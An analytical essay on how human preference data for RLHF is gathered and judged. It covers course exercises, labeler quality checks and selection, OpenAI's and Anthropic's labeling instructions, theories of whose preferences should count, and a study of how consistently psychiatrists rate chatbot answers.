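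Preference data takes up only about five of the 34 segments in these notes, and the course no longer lists labeling as graded work. Stanford University (2024) listed a final assignment in which students annotated data for instruction tuning (training on example answers) before applying RLHF. Stanford University (2025) instead had students train models to reason about math problems, with safety methods such as DPO as an optional extra, and the 2026 course kept that assignment. The 2026 course also spends two lectures on data and an entire assignment on turning raw web pages into training text. But students do that work by writing programs that filter and deduplicate text, and they don't judge answers themselves in any of the 2026 assignments.

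CS329X, a Stanford course on human-centered language models, grades students on labeling. In *Learning from Human Preferences*, Yang announces a first homework in which students label their own preferences and then adapt a model to them. On one slide, Yang urges them to "take annotation seriously". The students can judge the result unusually well because they use the model trained on their own labels. A student who always chose brief answers will notice if the model still gives long ones.

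But a dataset from one person avoids some of the difficulties of a real project. The student doesn't have to explain "better" to anyone, and nobody else's judgments conflict with theirs. The lecture itself spends 5 or 10 minutes on the limitations of human feedback, depending on which version of the outline is right, compared with 15 minutes each on RLHF and on DPO and related methods. Yang's homework therefore teaches students how well a model can pick up one person's taste, while Zhao's exercises teach them how hard it is to get several people to apply the same standard.

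### Checking the labelers' work

Once the labelers have started, someone has to find out whether they are still reading carefully. Zhao's second lecture recommends five checks:

1. Calibration sets: regular tests on pairs with known answers.
2. Gold prompts: pairs on which experts agree, mixed in with the ordinary work.
3. Drift monitoring: tracking agreement over time to catch tiredness or confusion.
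4. Agreement between labelers on the same pairs.
5. Audits by subgroup, to see whether some groups of labelers judge differently from others.

One of Zhao's examples is a labeler who, after 200 pairs, starts choosing whichever answer comes first. Drift monitoring should reveal this as falling agreement, but it won't help if the whole pool shares a habit from the beginning. When every labeler trusts a confident tone, agreement stays high and the model learns to sound confident when it is wrong. Zhao therefore tells students to look for shared biases as well.

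Bista covers the same topics in section 19.9 of the textbook. The section has an introduction, a list of three problems and a table of remedies. Judgments vary with culture, expertise, tiredness and interface design, among other things. In the table, Bista recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits if labels change over time, and fact-checking or experts if labelers prefer fluent but wrong answers. The section is a good checklist for someone who already knows how to carry out these steps, but it won't teach a newcomer how large a calibration set should be or what to do with a labeler who fails. The chapter's table of evaluation measures also omits agreement between labelers.

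Zhao covers agreement at greater length but explains one part of it badly. In the first lecture, students run a short script that flips a share of the labels at random, trains a simple classifier and measures its accuracy against the original labels. In the slides, Zhao predicts about 83% accuracy when 20% of the labels are wrong, and presents this as the maximum for any learner. The formula beside it, $1 - 2p$ for an error rate $p$, gives 60% instead, but a learner can exceed both figures. Random errors largely cancel out, so with enough examples a good learner can recover the original labels almost perfectly. Even with the script's 1,200 training examples, a rough calculation gives around 95%. The errors do limit accuracy measured against new labels with the same error rate, which can't exceed 80% on average.

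If errors are random, a team can usefully spend its money on more pairs, even if nobody improves the individual labels. But Zhao adds that errors in preference data tend to be systematic, and systematic errors don't cancel out. If labelers choose the longer answer whenever they are unsure, another 10,000 pairs from the same people will teach the model the same habit more firmly. To correct this, the team has to change the instructions, the time limit or the labelers.

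### Why practice might help

The argument for teaching collection this way is that students learn to judge data by making it. After voting for a long answer full of invented facts, a student has more reason to doubt the next dataset than after only reading that labelers favor long answers. The student also knows to ask how much time the labelers had, what they were told to reward, and whether anyone checked the facts.

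Mistakes also do less harm in practice exercises. Lambert, Zhao and the labeling specialist all describe collection as a process that goes wrong at first. A student who writes contradictory instructions loses a few minutes of class time, while a company that does so may have to throw out the first weeks of data from a $500,000 contract. But students can't learn everything this way. Voting on one pair doesn't show them how boring the two-hundredth is, and a class of computer science students is likely to be less varied than a model's eventual users.

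Few people seek out labeling experience on their own. At the 2023 tutorial, the specialist asked who wanted to do RLHF, and everybody raised a hand. The specialist then asked who wanted to annotate the data, and only five or ten people kept their hands up. A course that requires labeling will reach people who would otherwise never try it.

None of these guides compares students who labeled data with students who only read about it, so the claim that the first group builds better datasets is only a plausible guess. The exercises do show that capable, well-meaning students produce poor labels when they hurry. This makes it less likely that poor labels in commercial datasets are mainly the fault of lazy or unskilled workers.

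### When a careful labeler fails the test

Most quality checks reward labelers for agreeing with an expert's answer key or with other labelers, so a careful labeler with different preferences can look like a bad worker. Bista's list of problems encourages this confusion by putting mistakes and disagreement together under "label noise", although Bista acknowledges in the next item that several answers may be valid for people with different intentions. At the tutorial, the specialist said the core challenge of labeling is making annotators understand the task "the same way as you do".

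The earlier example of 100 labelers, of whom 73 prefer detailed answers and 27 prefer brief ones, can show how a test removes a point of view. Assume that all of them read carefully, and that the team gives everyone 20 test pairs and drops anyone who gets fewer than 15 right. One test could use only pairs in which one answer is obviously better. Another could use ten of those pairs and ten that differ only in the amount of detail, for which the answer key always favors the more detailed answer.

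| Labeler | Score with 20 obvious pairs | Score with 10 obvious pairs and 10 about detail |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, prefers detail | 20 | 20 |
| Careful, prefers brevity | 20 | 10 |
| Guesses at random | About 10 | About 10 |

The first test removes nearly all the guessers (about 2% would pass by luck) and keeps both groups of careful labelers. The second can't distinguish a labeler who prefers brevity from one who isn't reading, so it removes all 27. The remaining labelers agree about detail, so the team's agreement rate goes up, which looks like an improvement in quality.

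Filtering can change real datasets considerably. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a study of two RLHF datasets, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed labelers whose responses were highly inconsistent. This flipped the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Whoever sets the cutoff for inconsistency therefore has some control over what the model learns to treat as harmful.

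The size of the change in these results doesn't show whether filtering made the verdicts better or worse. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many responses aren't preferences, because people answer without holding an opinion or understand the same question differently. Filtering improves the verdicts if the removed labelers had no settled views, but worsens them if those labelers had views that the test failed to recognize.

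One defense of strict checks is that some projects don't aim to collect the labelers' own preferences. In what Coyne calls the "extension" model, labelers stand in for the designers and apply the designers' standards to more examples than the designers could judge themselves. OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers wrote openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tested applicants partly on agreement with their own rankings. Under the extension model, a labeler who ignores an instruction to reward detail has made a mistake, even if preferring brevity is sensible. This defense only works if the developers are as open as OpenAI was, because a company that selects labelers for agreement with its staff can't present the result as what people in general prefer.

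Test pairs with a known answer are harder to prepare for preference data because preferences are subjective. The specialist suggests using obvious cases, such as a good answer paired with one from a clearly weaker model. This corresponds to the first test in the table, which checks whether labelers are paying attention without asking them to share the team's taste. It misses labelers who read carefully but misunderstand the instructions on difficult pairs.

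Zhao answers the objection most directly. On one slide, Zhao contrasts traditional labeling, where disagreement is noise to reduce, with preference labeling, where it is "legitimate difference". In a discussion question, Zhao then asks when disagreement is valuable and when a team should eliminate it, and whether the answer is the same for harmfulness as for the correctness of a math solution. Zhao's audits by subgroup help teams apply this. If a test removes 5% of labelers under 30 and 25% of those over 60, the team should examine its answer key before blaming the older labelers.

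However, the supervision contract can also hide differences between labelers. If the instructions tell everyone to prefer the shorter of two equally accurate answers, people who like detail will comply, and the data won't show their preference. Agreement rises, but nobody has measured how much the labelers differ. Zhao acknowledges a tension between agreement and diversity but doesn't tell students how to resolve it. A team could first run a small round with open instructions, as in the vote on opportunity cost, and see where people differ before it writes rules about those points. Lambert's lecture also lists whether disagreement is noise or signal as an open question.

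Zhao's checklist for documenting a dataset includes the full instructions, the makeup of the labeler pool and the criteria for removing labelers. This record at least lets someone who downloads the dataset later see that the team dropped 27 people for failing a test on detail. To find out how those people's judgments would have affected the model, that user would also need the discarded judgments.

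## Guides that ask whose preferences count

A team can document every labeler it hired or dismissed without asking whether those were the right people to decide. A few guides discuss this question in its own right. The most detailed is Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), an open textbook by Sang Truong, Andreas Haupt and Sanmi Koyejo. In chapter 6, *Whose?*, they argue that every technical choice in a system that learns from preferences is also a choice about whose preferences matter. This is exaggerated, since some settings make no difference to anyone, but the chapter gives good examples at four stages.

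### From elicitation to decision

The running example is peer review, not language-model labeling. A machine learning conference has 10,000 papers and 5,000 reviewers, and an AI assistant learns from past reviews to help reviewers write new ones. Its designers have to make four choices:

1. Elicitation: whose reviews to learn from. They could observe everyone equally, concentrate on people who write long, punctual reviews, or pick whichever reviewer would reduce the model's uncertainty most.
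2. Learning: which patterns the model can represent. The standard Bradley–Terry model gives each option a fixed value, so it misjudges reviewers whose preferences change when they are overworked.
3. Aggregation: how much each person counts. Pooling all the reviews gives the most weight to whoever writes the most.
4. Decision: when to follow a preference. The assistant could help a harsh reviewer write harsh reviews, or it could suggest kinder ones.

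Aggregation applies most directly to RLHF. Suppose two full-time labelers judge 400 pairs each and eight part-timers judge 25 each. The DPO loss averages over pairs, so the two full-timers get 80% of the weight. One of the chapter's exercises asks readers to derive a version of DPO that weights two groups equally, however many pairs each supplied. Weighting the ten labelers equally would cut the full-timers' combined share to 20%, but each part-timer's pair would then count 16 times as much as a full-timer's. Part-timers' misclicks would matter far more, and the 1,000 pairs would be about as informative as 308 equally weighted ones.

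The chapter's remedy at the learning stage needs more work before it would help with preference pairs. It scores reviewer $i$'s interest in paper $j$ as

$$H_{ij} = U_i^\top V_j - \lambda n_i$$

where $U_i^\top V_j$ is how well the paper suits the reviewer, $n_i$ is the number of papers they have already reviewed and $\lambda$ is the effect of each one. The last term is the same for every paper, so it cancels when a reviewer compares two of them. The model can predict that a tired reviewer will turn down more papers, but not that tiredness changes which of two they prefer. For labelers, the extra term would have to differ between the answers, for example as a bonus for length that grows when the labeler is in a hurry.

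An exercise on the decision stage shows a possible drawback of overriding people's preferences. On its scale of tone, 30% of reviewers prefer −0.8 (harsh) and the rest prefer 0.6 (constructive). If the assistant moves every reviewer's tone halfway towards a community standard of 0.3, the average harm to the papers' authors falls from 0.24 to 0.075. However, the constructive reviewers drop to 0.45, although nobody had complained about them. Truong, Haupt and Koyejo compare this to the question of whether a language model should satisfy every request or refuse harmful ones.

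### Behavior depends on circumstances

The chapter's most useful idea for RLHF is what it calls the inversion problem. A system observes behavior $B$ and tries to infer a mental state $M$, such as a preference or expertise, but behavior also depends on the context $C$:

$$P(B \mid M, C) \neq P(B \mid M)$$

In one exercise, 60% of reviewers are experts in both a junior and a senior group. Seniors have enough time for 90% of their reviews and juniors for 30%. With enough time, experts write long reviews (at least 500 words) in 90% of cases and non-experts in 20%. Without it, the figures are 30% and 10%. The exercise gives each group only one of these two sets of figures, so the calculations here assume that time affects both groups equally. Seniors then write long reviews 58% of the time and juniors 34%. A designer who samples reviewers by how often they write long reviews would therefore query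 seniors 1.7 times as often as juniors, even though the groups are equally expert. Short reviews are also more likely to come from experts in the junior group, where experts wrote 47% of them, than in the senior group, where they wrote only 23%.

One review question, left for the reader to answer, is how the problem applies to crowdworkers paid per comparison. One answer is that paying this way rewards speed, so labelers may pick the longer response without checking it, as the hurried students in CS336 did. The dataset then shows a preference for length that the labelers don't have.

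Stanford's main remedy at the elicitation stage is stratified sampling. The designers divide the population into groups, such as junior and senior reviewers, and collect a minimum amount of data from each. They can still pick the most informative reviewers within a group. If 30% of reviewers are senior, sampling by long reviews in the exercise above would produce a dataset that is 42% senior, and proportional stratified sampling would bring this back to 30%. However, they need more data to reach the same average accuracy.

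Stratified sampling doesn't solve the inversion problem, because the juniors in the sample are still writing at midnight. Someone also has to choose the groups. The chapter points out that $k$ yes-or-no characteristics produce $2^k$ subgroups, so six characteristics would split 1,000 judgments into 64 subgroups of about 16 each, too few to learn much about any one subgroup.

### The 10% bias and the 40% gap

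The chapter describes how a 10% sampling bias can become a 40% gap in performance. The assistant serves seniors slightly better, so they use it more and supply more data, which improves it further for them. The figures illustrate what could happen under assumed rules and were not measured. The textbook is also inconsistent about how long the gap would take to develop. A worked example gives one feedback cycle, while a later passage and Stanford's slides, *Whose Preferences?*, give 15 rounds.

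The chapter's own formula fits neither. If seniors start with assistance 1.1 times as good, the ratio after $T$ rounds is $1.1^{1.2^T}$. Their advantage is 12% after one round, about 40% after seven and more than 300% after 15. In an exercise with slightly different rules, the suggested settings give both groups equally good assistance after one round and juniors better assistance after two. Whether a small bias grows therefore depends heavily on the assumptions.

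The feedback loop also depends on reviewers using the assistant they supply data for, because people it serves badly can then stop contributing. Hired labelers get paid whether or not they like the finished model, so the loop is more plausible for products that learn from their own users' clicks and ratings.

### Three of four reading routes skip it

Stanford suggests four routes through the textbook. Practitioners read chapters 1, 2 and 4. Readers who already know the economics of choice read the same chapters but only skim chapter 1. Readers with a strong machine learning background study chapters 2 to 4. Only the route on computation and society includes chapter 5, on combining preferences, and chapter 6. Stanford's *Teaching Materials* lists slides for chapters 1 to 6 but problem sets only for chapters 1 to 4.

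The *Conclusion* of Stanford's book calls chapter 6 "the critical turn" and says that fairness constraints and involving affected people are essential to responsible development. Yet the routes for the readers most likely to build such a system leave the chapter out.

Students who take the related course in person cover some of this material. The schedule of Stanford's *CS329H Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2026) has 18 sessions, including one on impossibility theorems, one on fairness and two under the heading "Inversion". Students must attend all four.

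Practitioners taking a short route could reasonably skip the chapter's fairness theorems, but the chapter also has a template that would fit on a single page of any route. For each design decision, the team writes down which value it puts first, which it sacrifices, who benefits, who loses, why this is acceptable and what would reduce the harm. A team could fill this in for its choice of labelers in a few minutes.

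### Costs, rewards and preferences

Lambert's textbook discusses the more basic question of whether a single score can represent a preference at all. Chapter 10 begins with the question of which of two AI-written poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. This question has no correct answer, unlike the question of who is president.

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* traces RLHF to fields with different ideas of what "better" means. Engineers who control machines minimize quantities they can measure, such as the energy a robot uses. Reinforcement learning took the idea of a reward from psychologists' work on animal learning and made it a number to maximize. People's preferences change with time, context and the alternatives on offer. Lambert says that the field treated measured quantities, rewards and preferences as interchangeable. It used human preferences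 in algorithms designed for a fixed reward, so the algorithms' guarantees no longer held. A higher score in Go is a better result by definition, but a higher score from a reward model means only that the model predicts people would like the answer more.

The usual license for using a single score is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It applies to a person whose preferences meet four conditions:

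- Completeness: the person can rank any two options or call them equally good.
- Transitivity: if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
- Continuity: if they prefer A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to them as B.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't reverse their order.

A person whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if maximizing the average of a single number, called utility. Lambert says in his lecture that essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF, because preferences drift during labeling, depend on framing, can be circular when the options are complex, and have several dimensions.

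Some of these reasons count more against the theorem than others. Circular preferences violate transitivity. Having several dimensions doesn't by itself violate any condition, since someone can weigh rent against location and still rank every apartment. Someone whose preferences drift can still have a utility function at any given time, though it will go out of date. Continuity and independence concern gambles, which labelers don't normally judge, so preference pairs can't show whether these conditions hold. Yet the reinforcement learning step maximizes an average score. Apart from the penalty for moving away from the reference model, it treats answers that always score 1 as equal to answers that score 3 half the time and −1 the other half, although many people would want the consistent answers for medical advice.

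A more basic difficulty is that the theorem describes one person's preferences, while a reward model is usually fitted to a group's. Suppose three labelers rank three answers as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each labeler is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the group's preferences form a cycle. Fitted to these votes, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, although each vote was 2–1.

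*The History and Risks* also lists practitioners' unstated assumptions. One is that a model contains only the preferences in its training data. This is doubtful because a reward model starts out as a language model with its own biases, so even a perfectly chosen labeler pool wouldn't fully determine the result. The paper also raises the questions of how many people it takes to represent a population and whether professional labelers follow their instructions or their own values.

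Lambert's chapter includes much of this history but omits the numbered assumptions, and it ends by listing ways that theory and practice differ. In the lecture, "Whose preferences count?" appears only in an aside. Readers get good reasons to distrust a single score but no method for choosing labelers. The publisher's summary, Manning's *The Nature of Preferences*, defends RLHF as still useful because in practice it deals with style and performance and doesn't try to settle human values. This defense is fair for the tone of a poem but less convincing when labelers decide what counts as harmful.

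### Three roles for a labeler

Coyne's paper is for researchers, but it offers the method that these textbooks lack. Before choosing labelers, a team decides what the labelers' judgments are for. In the extension model, which InstructGPT fits, labelers apply the designers' standards. In the evidence model, labelers tell the designers something about the facts or about the community's views. In the authority model, labelers decide as representatives of the public, and the designers have a reason to follow their decisions even when the designers disagree.

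The table applies Coyne's distinctions to a hypothetical case. A user asks how to pick a simple door lock, the model explains how, and 60 of 100 labelers call the answer harmful.

| Role | Who labels | What they answer | How the team checks | What the 60–40 vote means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who apply company policy reliably | Does this fit company policy? | Against the designers' own labels | The designers can overrule it |
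| Evidence about facts | Locksmiths, burglary investigators | Given what you know, would this help a burglar? | Agreement between experts | Some evidence that it would |
| Evidence about views | A representative sample | Do you find this harmful? | Whether the sample matches the population | About 60% of people object |
| Authority | A random, representative panel | Should the model be allowed to say this? | Whether the selection was fair | A decision, under a rule set in advance |

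Under the extension model, if company policy permits information that any library has, the 60 labelers misread the policy and the team should clarify its instructions. The same 60 votes from a representative panel would give the company a reason to make the model decline.

Coyne defends majority voting on factual questions with Condorcet's jury theorem. If experts judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%. But if each is right 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right only 25% of the time. The theorem also doesn't help if the experts all learned the same mistake.

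When the goal is to measure the community's views, Coyne recommends keeping the percentage of labelers who gave each answer and not testing for agreement, since labels should differ when the public is divided. However, one of the suggested wordings asks whether the community would find something offensive, which could hide that division. If 60% of people object and everyone knows it, all 100 labelers would correctly answer yes, and the dataset would show no disagreement. Labelers in a representative sample should report their own views instead.

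A company that uses the authority model can't also use the extension model's tests of whether labelers agree with its staff. Coyne names "jury learning", a method that lets developers choose which groups of labelers decide and in what proportions, as an example of the authority model. It is a weak example by Coyne's own criteria, because a jury hand-picked by the developer is neither random nor necessarily representative. Coyne also counts the original DPO paper as compatible with any of the models, because it takes preference data for granted. The guides that begin with a downloaded dataset do the same.

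Coyne advises using separate processes for separate qualities: extension for style, evidence for offensiveness and factual accuracy, and authority for political controversies. That costs more, and the results still have to be combined. If a representative panel wants caution and the company's style guide calls for directness, someone has to decide which matters more. Coyne acknowledges this and suggests asking which of the three models should settle such conflicts, but that doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the model.

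### Does a company owe labelers any authority?

A commercial developer may object that it owes labelers no authority over how its model behaves, because it pays them for a service, owns the model, and has to answer for any damage.

Coyne accepts much of this. Doing the job doesn't by itself give a lone labeler authority. A group can gain some, but only if it is representative and the developer has agreed to give its decisions weight. Coyne also thinks that developers' property rights favor the extension model for style and helpfulness, and that keeping decisions with the developer makes it clear who is to blame. The reply is only that an organization can hand over some of its power, as governments do when they set up independent agencies. This shows that a company could bind itself to a panel's decisions, but it doesn't show that the company must do so.

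The case for an obligation rests on how a model affects people, including those who don't use it. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's cheerful tone can use another one, but someone whose neighbors all get their political information from it can't opt out of the consequences and never agreed to the developer's terms. Coyne argues that decisions with such consequences are more legitimate if a representative body makes them. But legislatures and regulators could also provide public authority, and a company can't dissolve them when it dislikes a decision. The objection therefore holds for tone but not as a general rule, though this doesn't show that labelers are the right people to hold the power.

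The objection also doesn't affect the evidence model, because a developer that owes labelers nothing may still want to know what its customers find offensive. Ownership also doesn't excuse a misleading description. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a developer appears to have passed decisions to experts or the public but has kept control. A company that overrules the 60–40 vote on lock picking can defend the answer as its own policy, but it would be misleading to advertise it as the public's choice.

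## Labeling instructions and expertise: whose judgment a label records

A company can also determine the result of a vote in advance by telling labelers what to reward. Many tutorials call the labels "human preferences", which suggests that each one records what a person happened to like. Zhao's students write a contract for labelers to apply, so each label records what the contract favors instead. InstructGPT is the best-documented case for judging which description is more accurate.

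### How OpenAI chose its labelers

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a labeling company. Their screening had four parts:

- Flagging: applicants marked toxic, sexual, violent, political or otherwise sensitive text, and the researchers compared the results with their own.
- Ranking: applicants ordered several answers by quality, and the researchers again checked for agreement with themselves.
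- Writing: applicants answered prompts that needed tact, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 to 7.
- Self-assessment: applicants named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech.

The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement on the first two parts and a score of 6 on the third, but used their own judgment for the final selection. They used the self-assessment in place of hiring by demographic group, which they couldn't legally do.

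Only 19 labelers answered a later survey about themselves. Three quarters of them were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote that the group clearly didn't represent everyone who would use the model or be affected by it.

OpenAI's customers wrote about 80% of the reward model's training prompts, and labelers had to guess what each customer wanted without seeing where the answer would appear. Their labels therefore reflect these guesses and OpenAI's criteria, not just their own wishes.

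### Two orders of priority

OpenAI published its labeling instructions along with the paper. It later deleted the full document, but Lambert recovered it and hosts a copy, noting that outsiders normally don't see such instructions. Answers should be helpful, truthful and harmless, according to the instructions, which include examples of each. The examples of helpfulness include not rambling and not assuming that "football" means the American game.

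For most tasks, the document ranks truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. Labelers should make an exception if one answer is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task isn't in a "high stakes domain" such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases they should ask themselves "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant", so some labels depend on personal preference despite the detailed instructions.

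However, these instructions are for the final evaluations, in which labelers graded the finished models. According to the same paper, labelers put helpfulness first when producing the training data. Lambert describes the document as the specification that shapes the labels, but the reward model was trained on labels made under a different order of priority. A guide that shows students this document without mentioning the difference will mislead them about what InstructGPT learned.

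Other published instructions make different choices. Lambert (2023), in *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, adapted part of OpenAI's document but defined the helpful answer as the one "you personally find more useful". Mercor, a company that supplies labelers, ranks helpfulness first, accuracy second and harmlessness third in its template, *Example RLHF guidelines*. In the introduction, Mercor tells labelers that the project is meant to find out which responses people prefer, although the fixed order partly decides this in advance. Labelers must also explain any trade-offs in writing, so the buyer can at least see where the order was hard to apply.

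Suppose a tenant asks how to get a deposit back from a landlord. Answer A is a complete letter, ready to send, that gets one deadline slightly wrong. Answer B is accurate but only describes the law in general terms. A labeler who has noticed the error would probably choose as follows:

| Instructions | What counts most | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, training data | Helpfulness | A |
| OpenAI, final evaluations | Truthfulness and harmlessness, with no exception for legal advice | B |
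| Lambert, 2023 | Whatever the labeler finds more useful | Depends on the labeler |
| Mercor | Helpfulness, then accuracy | A |

The same person could therefore give opposite labels in two projects without changing their mind. If the question were about a cake recipe, OpenAI's exception would apply and the second row would change to A as well.

Instructions may also explain some of the finished model's habits. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict this and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging came partly from their instruction to reward "epistemic humility", meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty. A user who hadn't seen the instruction might reasonably attribute the hedging to timid labelers. The researchers didn't test their explanation by training a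 second model without the instruction, and they called for more study of how different instructions affect a model.

Labelers also received guidance beyond the written instructions. The researchers revised the instructions during the project and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. At first they asked labelers whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but this required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. They asked about specific features instead, such as whether the answer contained violent content.

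### Anthropic's looser guidance

Anthropic's researchers took nearly the opposite approach and left most of the definition to crowdworkers. They write in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they hoped varied judgments from a crowd would be as valuable as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset.

Anthropic's researchers invited experienced US-based workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for short online tasks, and about 20 of them produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read these workers' conversations with the model and kept working with those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They assumed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and didn't select anyone for agreement with other labelers or with the researchers. When they checked later, they agreed with the crowdworkers on only about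 63% of comparisons. The labels therefore came largely from people whose writing had impressed Anthropic's staff, so the team influenced the labels through its choice of workers even though it gave them few instructions.

The researchers insisted on one rule, that "lying isn't helpful". But they didn't expect labelers to check many facts, and labelers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. In practice, the rule covered only falsehoods that labelers could notice while reading.

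The reward model made similar mistakes. In its three most confident errors on a separate test, it preferred a polished but misleading answer to one that admitted ignorance. In one case, it preferred an answer stating that the United States has 270 presidential electors, when the total is 538 and 270 is the number needed to win. Labelers' failure to check facts may not be the only cause, because the researchers had written that answer by hand and the reward model had learned only from answers written by AI models.

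Anthropic also asked labelers different questions for two sets of comparisons. For about 118,000 comparisons, labelers asked for help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest answer. For about 44,000 others, they tried to provoke the model into bad behavior (red-teaming) and picked the *more harmful* answer. Reward models trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. The conversations also differed, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions. Still, a label from this dataset is hard to interpret without knowing which question the labeler answered.

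This probably explains the example in Hugging Face's exercise, where the "chosen" answer declines to list cuss words. The pair looks like red-teaming data. If so, the labeler had no instruction to favor refusals and picked the list of cuss words as the more harmful answer. The dataset would have marked the refusal as "chosen" only because it was the other answer in the pair. A learner who reads "chosen" as "the answer a person picked" would wrongly conclude that the labeler picked the refusal.

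### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

If ordinary labelers miss false claims, a natural remedy is to hire people who know the subject. Bista's textbook recommends experts for this problem, and Mercor's template assigns labelers topics in their own field. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested how consistent expert judgments are in mental health, where a bad answer can do serious harm:

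1. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, varying how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, answered each one.
2. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going through the rating scales and practicing on other examples.
3. Each psychiatrist rated all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written them.
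4. The researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes about how they had decided.

The main measure was the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or from error. A value of 1 is perfect, and the researchers follow the convention of treating anything below 0.40 as poor. All eight factors fell below 0.40 for a single psychiatrist's ratings.

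Averaging several ratings gives a steadier result. If one rater's reliability is $\rho$, the average of $k$ similar raters has a reliability of

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

The last column of the table gives this formula's estimate of how many psychiatrists would bring the average to 0.75, which counts as excellent under the same convention.

| Factor | One psychiatrist | Average of three | Psychiatrists needed for 0.75 |
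|---|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 8 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 12 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 14 |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 32 |

Hiring enough experts would therefore produce a stable number, but that number might not match any expert's view. In the interviews, the three experts described different approaches. Expert A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. Expert B worried that a safe but cold answer would make the person close the chat and not seek help. Expert C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which the model has no access to.

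The experts differed most over boundaries, the factor for how clearly an answer states the limits of an AI model. Expert C gave high marks only if the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and rated 332 of the 360 answers 2. Expert A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. A rated 170 answers 4, and C rated 163 of those 2. Jafari and colleagues argue that both positions are clinically defensible and that a 3, the midpoint, represents neither.

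### Should a team still hire experts?

These figures don't apply directly to preference pairs. If one psychiatrist is always a point stricter than another, the difference counts as disagreement under this measure, but both would choose the same answer from any pair. Such differences probably explain some of the low reliability, since A's ratings averaged 4.19 and C's 3.64. The models' answers may also have been similar in quality, which would leave less real variation to detect.

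Comparing answers in pairs would create a different problem for the boundaries factor. C gave 92% of answers the same mark, so about 85% of random pairs would be ties for C. If a team discarded ties, most of its labels on this factor would come from the other two psychiatrists. C, the strictest expert, would have almost no influence on the reward model, and the dataset wouldn't show that C considered nearly all the answers inadequate.

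The evidence only weakly suggests that professional outlook caused the disagreement. With only one psychiatrist for each approach, the study can't separate the effect of an approach from one person's habits. The psychiatrists explained their ratings afterward, and people tend to make their past decisions sound more principled than they were. Nobody rated the same answer twice, so it's unclear how consistent each psychiatrist was.

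The paper is also inconsistent about the scales. It describes 5 as the best mark on every factor, but later treats high marks on the two harm factors as meaning more harm. C gave the highest marks on both, so under the first reading C saw the least harm in the answers. Under the second, C saw the most, which fits a generally strict outlook.

Jafari and colleagues report that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, although the paper's figures show slightly more disagreement about answers that might reinforce hallucinations. The gap between suicide and attention-deficit disorder, where the psychiatrists agreed most, was statistically significant but small, at 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

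The researchers doubt that more discussion would have resolved the differences, because one expert would have had to give up a clinical philosophy. Their doubt is justified if the aim is to record what each psychiatrist believes. But a developer could settle the dispute over boundaries with one sentence in the instructions, such as "An answer must state that it comes from an AI to score above 2." All three could apply that rule whether or not they agreed with it. The labels would then match, but they would record the developer's decision, even though psychiatrists assigned them. In Coyne's terms, the experts would be extending the designers' judgment instead of supplying evidence.

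Hiring experts is good advice for catching errors that others would miss, but a team still has to decide what counts as better. Jafari and colleagues recommend measuring reliability separately for each factor and asking experts to state their approach before they start, so that ratings based on different approaches can be kept separate. A crisis hotline could then give more weight to experts whose approach suits its callers. This is harder for a general chatbot, because its developer doesn't know whether the next user is in crisis or just curious.

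Labelers without professional training bring their own backgrounds too. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, asked 30 crowdworkers to rate the fairness of short texts and explain which parts of their identity or experience had affected each rating. Many gave detailed reasons, and the relevant part of their background changed from text to text, so a fixed list of age, gender and nationality would have missed some of it. But people asked how their identity affected a judgment are likely to find some connection, and the study wasn't designed to measure how much the ratings changed. Participants also took 32 minutes on average, including an introduction, to judge two texts, and some found the personal questions emotionally demanding. A commercial project that allows about a minute per comparison couldn't do this for every label.

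### What companies disclose about their labelers

Guide authors can only teach what somebody has made public. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, searched the published documentation of six model families from five companies for answers to ten questions:

1. What objectives should the model meet?
2. Who chose them?
3. Which takes priority when they conflict?
4. How does the labeling work?
5. How did the company hire, select and prepare labelers?
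6. Where did the prompts come from?
7. Did anyone filter the preference data?
8. How much is there?
9. How did the company use it in training?
10. Did the company publish it?

On the fifth question, Chalkidis found the most detail in papers from 2022 and very little after 2023.

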